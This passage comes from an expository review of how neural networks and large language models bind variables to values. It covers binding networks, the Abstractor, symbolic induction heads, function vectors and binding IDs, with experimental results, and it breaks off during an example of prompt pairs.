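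The algebra supports the account of retrieval better than the account of the residual stream. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, and the keys do not appear in it. If a head looks up the subject and retrieves *cats*, the output contains *cats* but not necessarily the information that *cats* is the subject. The output preserves the role only if the value also encodes it, or if the head writes to a part of the residual stream that later layers treat as the place for subjects.

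A more basic difficulty is that keys and values come from the same token state. Suppose one part of the state encodes the token's role and another part its identity. If W_K reads only the role and W_V only the identity, the key is a name that doesn't depend on the content it retrieves. But W_K can also read some of the identity. Let the key be (1, 0) for the first item and (0, 1) for the second, so that the query (1, 0) scores 1 with the first and 0 with the second. If the first item's identity adds (−0.7, 0) to its key and the second's adds (0.5, 0), the scores become 0.3 and 0.5. The head then retrieves more of the second item than of the first.

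Training will tend to correct such a leak only if it causes errors on the training data. The architecture therefore allows names to be kept separate from content but does not enforce it. Full separation would also limit an ordinary transformer, because a head can pass on a name only if the value contains it.

### Networks that enforce the separation

Some networks have this separation built in. *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory* (Webb, Sinha and Cohen, 2020) introduced the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, in which the part that learns the rule never receives the pictures the rule applies to. An encoder turns each picture into a vector. A separate controller, a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step), produces a key. The network stores the key and the picture vector side by side in separate columns of a memory.

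When a new picture arrives, the network compares its vector with all the stored picture vectors by dot product. Softmax turns the scores into weights for a sum of the corresponding keys. The network sends this sum to the controller, along with a confidence value for the match. This reverses the direction of ordinary attention, because the network searches by content and retrieves a name.

For an ABA sequence, the network stores the first picture under a key, k₁. The second picture doesn't match the first well, so the controller receives k₁ with low confidence, and the network stores the second picture under a new key, k₂. The third picture matches the first, so the controller receives k₁ with high confidence. For ABB, it would receive k₂ instead. In the ideal case, these inputs don't depend on which pictures are used, so a rule learned from a few pictures applies to all.

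Webb and colleagues tested the network on 100 pictures of characters, withholding most of them from training and using only the withheld ones in the test. The table gives average accuracies over ten trained networks in the hardest conditions:

| Task | Pictures in training | Binding network | Transformer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two pictures the same? | 2 | 100.0% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Which pair has the same relation as a given pair? | 5 | 95.0% | 79.8% | 50% |
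| Which picture completes a set of three? | 5 | 99.7% | 32.1% | 25% |

The binding network also scored at least 95% on a picture version of the ABA task after training on five pictures. It learned the tasks in 100 to 200 training updates, while the other networks took thousands or tens of thousands. Its keys were much the same for training pictures and new pictures, which meets the first condition for a pointer. The network still generalized well when a random, untrained projection replaced the encoder's learned layers, a change that considerably reduced the transformer's performance.

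These results support the claim that building in variable binding greatly reduces the variety of examples a network needs. They don't establish the stronger conclusion Webb and colleagues draw, that variable binding is necessary for human-like abstraction. With 15 pictures in training instead of two or five, the transformer scored 100.0%, 99.1% and 92.7% on the three tasks in the table. The binding network also depended on a technique that rescales the picture vectors relative to others in the same sequence. Without it, accuracy on the same-or-different task fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

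*A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020) compares the binding network with the Neural Turing Machine, an earlier network with an external memory. Both networks searched their memories by content, but the Neural Turing Machine had a single memory table and its controller received the pictures directly. The binding network generalized perfectly to new fillers, while the Neural Turing Machine did only slightly better than a recurrent network with no external memory. The paper attributes the difference to the binding network's two separate memory components, one of which refers to the other.

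The Abstractor brings a similar separation into the transformer. Altabaa, Webb and colleagues (2023), in *Abstractors and relational cross-attention*, leave the queries and keys as they are but replace the values with learned vectors called symbols. In their review of the relational bottleneck, Webb and colleagues contrast this with the cross-attention of standard transformers, in which a separate decoder supplies the queries but the values still come from the objects. The output of the Abstractor's attention at position i is

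Aᵢ = Σⱼ r̄ᵢⱼ sⱼ

where r̄ᵢⱼ is the relation score after softmax or another function, and sⱼ is the symbol for item j. Altabaa and colleagues call the symbols "akin to pointers" because they refer to objects without encoding their features.

In the simplest version, each position has its own symbol. If the symbols are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and the model uses the attention scores without softmax, the output at each position is the corresponding row of the relation matrix. For one-hot tokens, the third position gets (1, 0, 1) in an ABA sequence and (0, 1, 1) in an ABB sequence. The output identifies the matching positions but not their content, so a model that has to produce *ks* still needs to get that content some other way.

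Altabaa and colleagues therefore chose a design to suit each task. One task was to sort ten random objects by a hidden order and give the answer as a list of positions, such as "the fourth object comes first". The Abstractor's output contained all the information needed for this, so the decoder received nothing else. This model learned from far fewer examples than a standard transformer. It also far outperformed an otherwise identical model that used standard cross-attention instead of relational cross-attention. This is good evidence that the choice of values caused the improvement. Training first on a similar order helped the Abstractor learn the new order much faster but did not help the transformer.

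The answer to a mathematical problem, such as expanding (2x + 3)(x − 1), depends on both the symbols in the question and how they relate. For these problems, the decoder received output from both an ordinary encoder and an Abstractor. The combined model was more accurate during training than a standard transformer on all five kinds of problem, even when the transformer had about as many parameters.

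A version that separates names from content less strictly got the best results on these problems. It uses attention to choose a symbol for each object from a learned collection, rather than assigning symbols by position. The choice depends on some of the object's features, which Altabaa and colleagues suggest might encode its "syntactic role". A name that depends slightly on content can be more useful than one based only on position, at least when the task does not depend on relations alone.

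### A transformer with hand-written weights

The network that swaps phrases comes from a compiler, which translates human-written instructions into network weights. Smolensky and colleagues write the instructions as productions, which are rules with a condition and an action. For example, a production might assign the phrase label of position n to position N if both positions hold the same symbol. The compiler turns the condition into a match between a query and a key, and the action into a value. Each production becomes one layer with a single head.

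Each state in the network consists of registers, blocks of numbers reserved for particular variables, such as the position, the symbol and the phrase label. Each register holds its variable's current value as a one-hot vector. This is a tensor product representation in which the registers are the roles and their contents are the fillers. To copy one variable's value into another, the compiler puts an identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, in the part of the weight matrix that connects the two registers. The same weights copy any value, as Marcus requires of an operation over variables.

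In tests by Smolensky and colleagues, the compiled network made no errors on 1,000 examples from each of four test sets, including sets with longer phrases, more phrases and a different vocabulary. Transformers that they trained from scratch on the same kind of task scored under 1% on the different vocabulary. But only the trained transformers had to learn the task. The compiled network has no training data, so no symbol is unfamiliar to it, and its designers gave every symbol a code that the weights process in the same way. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work is about what transformers can compute, not what they can learn. They also prove that productions can express any computation a computer can perform.

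The proof applies to a modified transformer, and several modifications make its attention more like a pointer. A query selects exactly one position, and only if the key matches completely. If several keys match, the network normally takes the leftmost, and if none match, it leaves the state unchanged. After each step, it resets every register to a single clean value, so small errors cannot build up. Standard attention has none of these guarantees. When generating text, the network also passes its entire final state to the next position, whereas a standard language model passes on only the chosen token and looks up earlier states through attention.

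### Gating in working memory

Neuroscientists face a related problem in explaining working memory, the short-term store for keeping a few items in mind. In one family of theories, groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex serve as separate addresses, and deeper brain structures, including the basal ganglia, control access to them. Input gating determines whether an item enters memory and at which address, while output gating determines which address the brain reads. Webb and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Kriete and colleagues in which one population of neurons acts as a pointer to another by gating its activity. That model could handle many new combinations of roles and fillers.

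Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, investigated whether a transformer learns something similar without any built-in gates. They trained small models, with two layers of two heads each, on a text version of a human memory test. Each entry contains an instruction, a register and a symbol, and the model has to say whether the symbol is the same as the one the register currently holds:

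```
Reg0 holds Sym2, Reg1 holds Sym5
Ignore Reg0 Sym7   different
Store  Reg1 Sym2   different
Store  Reg1 Sym2   same
```

*Store* replaces the symbol in a register with the new one, while *Ignore* leaves the register unchanged. The registers are variables. Since either register can hold any symbol, the model cannot determine from a symbol alone which register it belongs in.

In the trained model, the keys encoded the instruction and the register as well as the symbol. Entries marked *Store* received 86.8% of the second layer's attention, and entries marked *Ignore* received only 0.4%. Soni and colleagues then used a form of activation patching to test keys and queries separately. When they replaced an entry's key with the key it would have had under *Ignore*, attention moved away from the entry, as if the entry had never been stored. When they changed the register in the query, attention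 moved to the entry stored for the other register. Both changes altered the model's answer as expected in every test. Changing the symbol in the query had no effect on attention, so the model was searching by register rather than content.

Keys acted like input gates and queries like output gates. The analogy is limited because an ignored item stays in the transformer's context, with a key that later queries do not match. The queries used only the register, but the keys also contained information about the symbol, so they were not pure addresses.

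Whether the models learned this mechanism depended on the task. In one control condition, each register had its own set of symbols, and a further set appeared only with *Ignore*. Models could succeed by learning which symbols went where, and they developed neither input nor output gating. In another condition, each register still had its own symbols, but any of them could appear with *Ignore*. These models learned input gating but not output gating. The architecture was the same throughout, so separate keys and values are not enough to produce pointers unless training also makes pointers useful.

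Even on the full task, models did not always learn the mechanism. Of 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights, five reached 100% accuracy and the rest averaged 97.7%. Soni and colleagues examined ten of them closely. The models with perfect accuracy generally learned the gates sooner and more completely. Some of the others never learned them properly, so a model can score highly without binding variables.

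Models trained on the full task did better on new combinations of symbol and register. When Soni and colleagues withheld 5% of the symbols from each register during training, these models scored 99.7% on the missing combinations. With 60% withheld, they still scored 95.3%. Models from the two control conditions scored 88.6% and 77.2% on unseen combinations. Every symbol in these tests had appeared in training with at least one register, and Soni and colleagues leave entirely new symbols to future work.

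## Do language models turn tokens into abstract variables?

Soni and colleagues trained their gating models on a task with named registers. Large language models learn from ordinary text, which doesn't mark variables, yet many of them can complete an ABA pattern of random tokens. Yang and colleagues gave this task to Llama-3.1 70B, an open model with 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. After two complete examples, the model produced the right third token 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head act in sequence. Symbol abstraction heads replace tokens with variables, symbolic induction heads predict which variable comes next, and retrieval heads fetch the token that the variable stands for.

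### One prompt in three stages

In full, the ABA prompt has a separator mark between items, and the model gives its answer after the last mark:

```
iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^
```

Symbol abstraction heads are mostly in the early layers and act at the third item of each complete line. At the second *iac*, the query encodes the token's identity, so it matches the key of the first *iac*. The value encodes only the matched token's position in its line, so the head outputs something like "first". It does the same at the second *ptest*. In an ABB prompt, the output would be "second". Yang and colleagues treat these two outputs as the variables A and B.

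Next, symbolic induction heads in the middle layers predict the next variable at the last separator. Their queries and keys encode position within a line, so the query at the last separator, where a third item should follow, matches the keys at the third items of the earlier lines. The values at those items hold the variable that the abstraction heads wrote there, so the symbolic induction head outputs A.

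Retrieval heads act at the same separator in later layers. The query now encodes A, the keys in the unfinished line encode each token's variable, and the values encode the tokens themselves. The query matches the key for *ks*, so the head outputs *ks*. Yang and colleagues compare this step to dereferencing in a computer program.

The last step works only if the model has already attached A to *ks*. Yang and colleagues assume that the model does this by adding a code for the variable to the residual stream at that token, similar to the binding IDs that other researchers have found in language models.

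### Separating variables from tokens

A head's output at the second *iac* might influence the answer because it carries the variable A or because it carries the token *iac*. To distinguish the two, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts that have the same tokens but different rules:

```
ABA                    ABB
iac   ilege iac        ilege iac   iac
ptest yi    ptest      yi    ptest ptest
ks    ixe              ixe   ks
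```

The correct answer to both prompts is *ks*, and each complete line ends with the same token in both. But the final *iac* belongs to variable A in the ABA prompt and to variable B in the ABB prompt. Suppose a head's output at the third items is copied from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the output carries only the token, nothing should change. If it carries the variable, the model should move towards *ixe*, the answer the ABB rule would give in the ABA prompt.

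This patch identifies symbol abstraction heads. Patching the same pair of prompts at the last separator identifies symbolic induction heads. The test for retrieval heads uses two prompts with the same rule but changes the last line from *ks ixe* to *ixe ks*, which changes the correct ABA answer from *ks* to *ixe*. Patching a head should then have an effect if the head carries the answer token, but not if it carries the variable, which is A in both prompts.

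The causal mediation score measures the size of the effect. For every possible next token, a language model computes a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Let f(c)[y] be the logit of token y after prompt c, and let c* be the same prompt with the patch. If y is the original answer and y* is the answer that the patch should produce, the score is

s = (f(c*)[y*] − f(c*)[y]) − (f(c)[y*] − f(c)[y])

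For example, suppose a patch lowers the logit of *ks* from 14 to 13.2 and raises the logit of *ixe* from 10 to 10.4. The score is (10.4 − 13.2) − (10 − 14) = 1.2. The patch has moved the model towards *ixe*, but *ks* still has the higher logit. A single head can therefore have a clear effect without changing the answer, which would take a score above 4 here.

Yang and colleagues averaged the scores over 200 prompts. With thousands of heads, some will score well by luck, so they also randomly shuffled the patched and unpatched results 5,000 times. They counted a head as significant only if its score passed a threshold that the highest-scoring head exceeded in fewer than 5% of the shuffles.

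### The three kinds of head in Llama-3.1 70B

The patches had effects where the proposal predicts, and only a small share of the heads had significant scores. Changing the rule had an effect in early layers at the third items and in middle layers at the last separator. Changing the answer token had an effect in later layers, also at the last separator. Part of this order is unavoidable, because information about the rule has to move from the examples to the end of the prompt before the model can use it there.

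The attention patterns provide more specific evidence. In the symbol abstraction heads, the third item of a line attended mainly to the first item in ABA prompts and to the second in ABB prompts. The pattern was sharper in the second example than in the first. Symbolic induction heads attended from the last separator to the third items of the complete lines. Retrieval heads attended from the same separator to *ks* in ABA prompts and to *ixe* in ABB prompts.

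Yang and colleagues then examined what the vectors inside these heads encode. They built four prompts from each of 40 sets of tokens, so that some pairs of prompts shared a variable at a given place and others shared a token. If a vector encodes the variable, it should be similar across prompts that share the variable, and likewise for tokens. The table shows how closely the measured similarities correlated with each prediction:

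| Kind of head | Vector | Variable | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Query | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Symbol abstraction | Key | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Symbol abstraction | Value | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Symbol abstraction | Output | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | Value | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | Output | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | Query | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Retrieval | Key | 0.50 | 0.23 |
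| Retrieval | Value | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| Retrieval | Output | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The values fit the proposal best. They followed the variable in the abstraction and induction heads and the token in the retrieval heads. The keys of the abstraction heads fit it less well. A head needs information about token identity to find a match, but these keys followed the variable much more closely than the token.

To test whether the model needs these heads, Yang and colleagues disabled them one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. For all three kinds, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads in the same layers, or heads chosen at random, they had to remove almost every head in the model to get the same result. In the symbolic induction heads, the correlation with the variable pattern was also higher on correct trials (0.63) than on errors (0.49).

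### How much of the token remains

The abstraction and induction heads produced somewhat more similar outputs for two prompts with the same variable when the prompts also shared a token. If the heads removed all trace of the tokens, sharing one would make no difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that these heads do not represent only variables.

Part of each head's output might still represent the variable in the same way for every token. A linear decoder, which can only take a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, was trained to tell A from B. It was then tested on prompts that shared no tokens with the training prompts. The decoder was right 98.63% of the time on outputs from the abstraction heads and 98.10% of the time on outputs from the induction heads. So the outputs contain both information about the tokens and a code for the variable that carries over to other tokens.

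A decoder shows that information is present in a vector, but the model may not use it in that form. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this with activation patching in three smaller models. She copied the outputs of the symbolic induction heads from an ABA prompt with ten examples into one with a single example. In one condition the two prompts shared tokens, and in the other they had none in common:

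| Model | No patch | Shared tokens | Different tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% |

In the Llama model, the rule transferred just as well between prompts with different tokens. In the other two models, the patch lost between a third and a half of its effect, so these heads' contribution in those models depends partly on the particular tokens.

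Human reasoning also depends on content. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that content-sensitive attention heads in Gemma 4 12B predicted people's accuracy on everyday reasoning problems better than heads sensitive to abstract form did.

### Induction heads

Symbolic induction heads are named after induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If *ptest yi* appears in a text and *ptest* appears again later, an induction head attends to *yi* and raises the probability that *yi* comes next. The head works for arbitrary tokens because it relies on the sequence in the prompt rather than associations from training.

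Repeating sequences in this way cannot solve the ABA prompt, because the last token is a separator and the correct answer, *ks*, never followed an earlier separator. The tokens that did are *ilege*, *iac*, *yi*, *ptest* and *ixe*. A symbolic induction head would instead continue a sequence of variables, predicting A after "A B A, A B A, A B".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines ordinary induction heads by their copying behaviour but argues that they also play a major role in learning from examples in general. Symbolic induction heads might therefore have been ordinary induction heads. To test this, Yang and colleagues used a prompt that repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. Across all heads, this measure had a correlation of only 0.11 with the score for symbolic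 induction. The researchers conclude that separate sets of heads perform literal copying and symbolic induction.

Ordinary induction heads may still contribute to the task despite that result. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) describes experiments that disabled the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest scores for ordinary induction. It concludes that these heads are essential for learning from a few examples and that they match patterns in a "fuzzy" way. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a low correlation across thousands of heads is weak evidence about how much the strongest induction heads contribute to ABA prompts.

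### Function vectors

Function vectors are much more closely related to abstract variables. When a prompt gives examples of a task, such as *hot–cold, big–small* for antonyms, a few attention heads produce outputs at the end of the prompt that identify the task. Adding these outputs together gives a function vector, and inserting it into the model's activations on another prompt can make the model perform the same task there. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the vectors as "references to functions", because a fixed shift between word embeddings cannot explain their effects.

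To find the heads responsible, researchers shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer illustrate a task. They then replace one head's output with its average output from intact prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between this measure and the symbolic induction score, so the two largely identify the same heads. When they applied the measure at the third item of each example instead, it correlated with the symbol abstraction score (0.47) but hardly at all with the symbolic induction score (0.06). They suggest that abstraction heads compute the function for each example and induction heads combine the results.

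To test the connection, Wessel averaged the outputs of 29 heads over many ten-example prompts in Gemma-2 2B, which gave one function vector for ABA and one for ABB. She then scaled each vector up 25 times and added it to prompts with no examples, such as *ks ixe*. The ABA vector raised the share of ABA completions from 1% to 86%, and the ABB vector raised the share of ABB completions from 11% to 89%. Because the vectors were averages over many different tokens, they could not have contained the answers.

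The effect depended on the retrieval heads. Disabling them reduced the shares to 13% and 29%. Disabling the symbolic induction heads reduced the ABA share to 65% but did not affect the ABB share. The vector thus replaced much of what the induction heads contribute, and the retrieval heads turned it into a token, as the three-stage account predicts.

Other evidence raises doubts about how abstract function vectors are. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted them for seven relations between words, including antonyms, synonyms and singular–plural, using open questions in English, open questions in another language and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, the vector from open questions was nearly orthogonal to the vector from multiple-choice questions. Inserting a vector from French antonym prompts into a prompt that called for English antonyms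 shifted the model's output towards French words, and inserting one from multiple-choice prompts shifted it towards an opening bracket.

Other heads represented each relation much more consistently across formats, but they had less influence on the answers. In Llama-3.1 70B, none of the 20 most consistent heads were among the 20 most influential. Yang and colleagues define symbol processing by two properties, invariance and indirection. Opiełka and colleagues argue that the consistent heads have these properties and that function vectors lack them.

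If symbolic induction heads are function-vector heads, this is a problem for calling them symbolic, though differences between the studies make the conflict less direct. The correlation of 0.86 comes from ABA and ABB prompts, while Opiełka and colleagues studied relations between words, for which the model may use partly different heads. Yang and colleagues showed that the code for the variable survives a change of tokens, but they did not vary the format of the prompts.

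### Other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the patching experiments in 12 more models, for a total of 13 from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. With ten examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family was nearly perfect on the task, and all of them had significant heads of each kind, in the expected order. The four GPT-2 models performed poorly, with very few significant symbol abstraction heads for ABA prompts and none for ABB prompts.

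The authors suggest that the mechanism may appear only with enough model size or training data. Size alone is an unlikely explanation, since the smallest model that succeeded, Gemma-2 2B, is only slightly larger than the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Li and Webb also trained models with the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 on this kind of task, and these developed symbol abstraction heads, though not the other two kinds of head. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that even a two-layer model can learn an abstract template from sequences built for that purpose.

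Wessel's experiments are an independent replication and also show how the mechanism changes with the number of examples. Gemma-2 2B completed only 17% of ABA prompts after one example, compared with 99% after ten. Yet all three kinds of head were already detectable after one example, and mostly the same heads ranked highest throughout. Their effects grew with more examples, and the strongest induction head's score on ABB prompts, for instance, rose from 0.9 to 7.4. In Qwen3 4B, the ranking of the top heads changed more. Wessel concludes that examples mostly strengthen a mechanism already in the model's weights.

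### Letter strings and word pairs

ABA and ABB are very simple rules, so Yang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1 70B on two kinds of analogy. In letter-string analogies, the model is given two examples of a change and applies it to a new string. The successor rule moves the last letter forward in the alphabet, as in *i j k → i j l*. The predecessor rule moves the first letter back, as in *j k l → i k l*. Both results begin with *i* and end with *l*, but the *i* is copied and the *l* is new under the successor rule, and the reverse is true under the predecessor rule. The rule can therefore change while those two letters stay the same. The model solved 99.2% of the successor problems and 82.0% of the predecessor problems.

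The verbal analogies used synonyms and antonyms. *Idle* is the right answer to *lazy* if the examples are synonyms and to *energetic* if they are antonyms, so the answer can again stay the same while the rule changes. The model preferred the correct word to the one the opposite rule would give in 77.0% of the synonym problems and 88.4% of the antonym problems, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

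Patching found significant heads of all three kinds in both tasks, again in early, middle and later layers. But they were often not the same heads. The table gives the correlations between the heads' scores in different conditions:

| Conditions compared | Abstraction | Induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Successor and predecessor | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
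| Synonym and antonym | 0.19 | −0.63 | 0.46 |
| ABA/ABB and letter strings | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| ABA/ABB and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.36 | −0.10 |
| Letter strings and word pairs | 0.08 | 0.34 | −0.05 |

The letter-string task uses some of the same attention heads as the ABA and ABB tasks, mainly for induction and retrieval. Wessel found the same in Gemma-2 2B, where the same induction head and the same retrieval head ranked highest in both kinds of task, but the top abstraction heads differed. The word-pair task shares few heads with either, apart from induction heads. Even within the word-pair task, heads with high induction scores for synonyms tended to have low or negative scores for antonyms.

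Yang and colleagues interpret this as one strategy that different heads carry out for different tasks. The evidence for a shared strategy is good for letter strings but weak for word pairs. Any model that solves a task from examples has to extract the rule, bring it to the end of the prompt and produce an answer, so finding heads that contribute to each step does not show that the steps work the same way across tasks.

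### Variables or columns?

Wessel describes the ABA task as essentially a three-column table with a copy operation. The task has only two rules, so ABA amounts to "copy the first column" and ABB to "copy the second". The variable A may then be just a column number.

This reading fits all three stages. Abstraction heads find which column matches the third item, induction heads bring the column number to the end of the prompt, and retrieval heads copy from that column. The last step resembles a task in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025), in which a model must output the symbol at a stated position. To solve that task, the model must be sensitive to position but can ignore what the symbols are. The only extra step in an ABA prompt is first working out the position from the examples.

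Yang and colleagues' account is itself partly positional, since they propose that the values in abstraction heads carry a token's place in its line. Their similarity analysis cannot distinguish place from variable for the first two items, because the first is A and the second is B under both rules. The keys and values of the abstraction heads and the keys of the retrieval heads all come from these two items, so their high correlations with the variable pattern are equally good evidence that they encode place.

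Yang and colleagues did test whether the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads encode an item's place in the line or the preceding variable, which they might encode by analogy with ordinary induction heads. They used the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The third item follows an A in the first rule and a B in the other two, so its place doesn't determine the preceding variable. The queries correlated more strongly with place (0.63) than with the preceding variable (0.33), as did the keys (0.73 and 0.29).

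For such rules, position is a better guide to the next variable than the previous variable is. In AABA, the first A is followed by another A and the second by a B, so knowing that the last variable was A does not determine what comes next. Still, the result means that these heads find the relevant items mainly by their position in a fixed layout.

The decoding result rules out one explanation without abstract variables, that the heads only encode particular tokens. It is not evidence against the explanation that they encode columns, because the signal for "first column" would be the same whatever the tokens are. The same applies to Wessel's patches between prompts with different tokens.

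Letter strings require more than copying because the model has to change one letter, but columns could still account for how it finds that letter. Yang and colleagues found that the feedforward layers between the attention layers had most of their effect after the retrieval heads, which suggests that the model first retrieves the letter and then moves it forward or back in the alphabet. An instruction such as "take the third letter and move it forward by one" requires a column and an operation, but no further variable.

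Word pairs are the best evidence against a purely positional account. Synonym and antonym prompts have the same layout, and the answer does not appear in the last line, so column numbers cannot distinguish the two rules. The heads must carry information about how the words are related. But these are mostly different heads from the ones that solve ABA prompts. Also, a code for "opposite of" identifies a function, not a variable with a value.

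Even if the variables are columns, the model does some binding. "First item in the line" is a role in Smolensky's sense, and the model can attach any of the tested tokens to that role and use the role to retrieve the token. To choose the right column, the model also has to detect that two items are the same. The experiments have not shown that it has a variable defined by that relation, such as "the item that occurs twice", which would stay the same if the item moved. This difference could affect how well the model generalises. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) cites evidence that symbol-based mechanisms are likely to generalise better than position-based ones.

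A change of layout could separate the two readings. Suppose that each line contained the word *um* at a different place:

```
iac um ilege iac
um ptest yi ptest
ks ixe um
```

A reader who skips the *um* still sees an ABA pattern and answers *ks*. But the last item now matches the first column in one example and the second in the other, so column number alone would not give the rule.

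## How do language models record which value belongs to which variable?

The three-stage account of the ABA task assumes that Llama-3.1 70B has already attached a role to *ks*. Ordinary sentences require the same kind of attachment. Suppose a model is given "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in Rome" and asked where Bob lives. Both cities are in the context, so something in the model's states has to connect *Rome* with *Bob*.

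### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) propose that the model gives both members of a pair a shared mark, which they call a binding ID. *Alice* and *Paris* get one ID, and *Bob* and *Rome* get another. To answer a question about Bob's city, the model retrieves the city whose ID matches Bob's.

They tested this mainly in LLaMA-30b, an open model with about 30 billion parameters. Each prompt described two people, each living in the capital of a different country, and asked which city one of them lived in. If Bob lived in the capital of Thailand, the model had to match Bob to *Thailand* and recall that its capital is Bangkok.

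The account makes two predictions. The first, factorizability, is that the state at *Thailand* contains the country and its ID, and nothing else that affects the answer. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt copied in the state at a country from another prompt with different people. If the second country in that prompt was Peru, the model should now place Bob in Lima. The model's answers changed as predicted. The researchers kept the states at later tokens fixed, so the copied state could not have worked by altering them.

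The other prediction is position independence, meaning that the model matches IDs regardless of where the words appear. Because LLaMA models add position information only when they compare queries with keys, Feng and Steinhardt could swap the apparent positions of the states at *Alice* and *Bob* without changing the states themselves. The answers hardly changed. When they swapped the positions of the countries, the model slightly preferred whichever country came later, regardless of whom the question was about.

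Feng and Steinhardt then tested whether the model simply adds the ID to the rest of the state. If so, the state at country a in pair k is

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) is the ID. (People have their own versions of f and b.) Subtracting the state of a country in the first pair from its state in the second leaves b(1) − b(0), counting the pairs from 0. The researchers estimated this difference from 500 samples. Adding it to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should exchange their IDs.

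| Change to the states | Correct for the first person | Correct for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the people's IDs | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Same changes to both, with random vectors | 97% | 100% |

The measure compares only the two answers in the prompt, so guessing would give 50%. Scores near zero mean the model consistently gave the other person's city. Swapping both sets of IDs restored the right answers, as expected if only the match between IDs matters.

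The IDs also lie on a continuum. Feng and Steinhardt made new IDs by adding and subtracting multiples of the ones they had found. These worked when the two pairs' IDs were far enough apart, but when the IDs were close together, the model's answers were no better than guesses. A dot product has trouble separating similar IDs, just as it has trouble separating similar words such as *cat* and *dog*.

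IDs from one task often worked in another. In prompts with three pairs, the model was right 88% of the time with IDs estimated from the same task, 80% with IDs from sentences about who likes which fruit, and 71% with IDs from sentences about coloured shapes. With no IDs, it was right 30% of the time, which is about chance. IDs also worked when they came from sentences that listed both people before either country and ended in "respectively". The model was right 87% of the time with these, so IDs do more than mark which words share a clause.

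Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in all the sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia models that they tested. In a multiple-choice task with options such as "A: Positive", however, the model Tulu-13b stored the letter A directly in the state at the end of *Positive*, rather than linking the two through an ID.

### An order number, independent of content

The IDs are closely related to the order of the pairs. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama2-7B lists of seven boxes and their contents, then asked about one box. In the middle layers, the states at the box named in the question lay along a line in the order the text had introduced the boxes. Moving the first box's state one step along this line usually made the model answer with the contents of the second box, and further steps produced the contents of later boxes. Some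 steps repeated an answer or skipped one, because the order is encoded on a continuous scale.

This order differs from token position. When Dai and colleagues put filler words in front of the list, every box moved later in the text, but its place on the line hardly changed. Feng and Steinhardt's test of position independence is compatible with an order number, because changing a state's apparent position leaves any number stored inside it intact.

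An order number meets an important condition for variable binding, since "second" is the same mark whichever person or city comes second. But it is an index rather than a role such as "owner" or "resident". Dai and colleagues also rewrote the lists so that the objects and boxes were scattered around, with no object in any box, and the order numbers of each object and its former box still corresponded closely. A match between numbers can connect *Bob* with *Rome*, but it indicates little about whether Bob lives in Rome, owns it or has nothing to do with it.

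### Three mechanisms for retrieving an answer

A model could also find *Rome* without counting pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, distinguish three mechanisms, which differ in the information that reaches the last token of the question:

- The positional mechanism works out that Bob is in the second pair and retrieves the city from the second pair.
- The lexical mechanism uses the name itself. The state at *Rome* contains the information that it goes with *Bob*, and a query for *Bob* matches it.
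- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that originates at the answer and leads back to it.

The third mechanism handles questions that the lexical mechanism cannot, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The lexical mechanism works for "Where does Bob live?" because *Rome* comes after *Bob*, so the state at *Rome* can include Bob's name. It fails for "Who lives in Rome?" because the state at *Bob* cannot include information from *Rome*, which comes later. Instead, attention copies a pointer to *Bob* from the state at *Bob* to the state at *Rome*. When *Rome* appears in the question, the model retrieves the pointer and follows it back to *Bob*.

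On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts like these:

```
Prompt 1                  Prompt 2
Alice lives in Paris      Bob lives in Paris
Bob lives in Rome         Alice lives in Oslo
Carol lives in Oslo       Carol lives in Rome
Dan lives in Lima         Dan lives in Lima
Where does Dan live?      Where does Alice live?
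```

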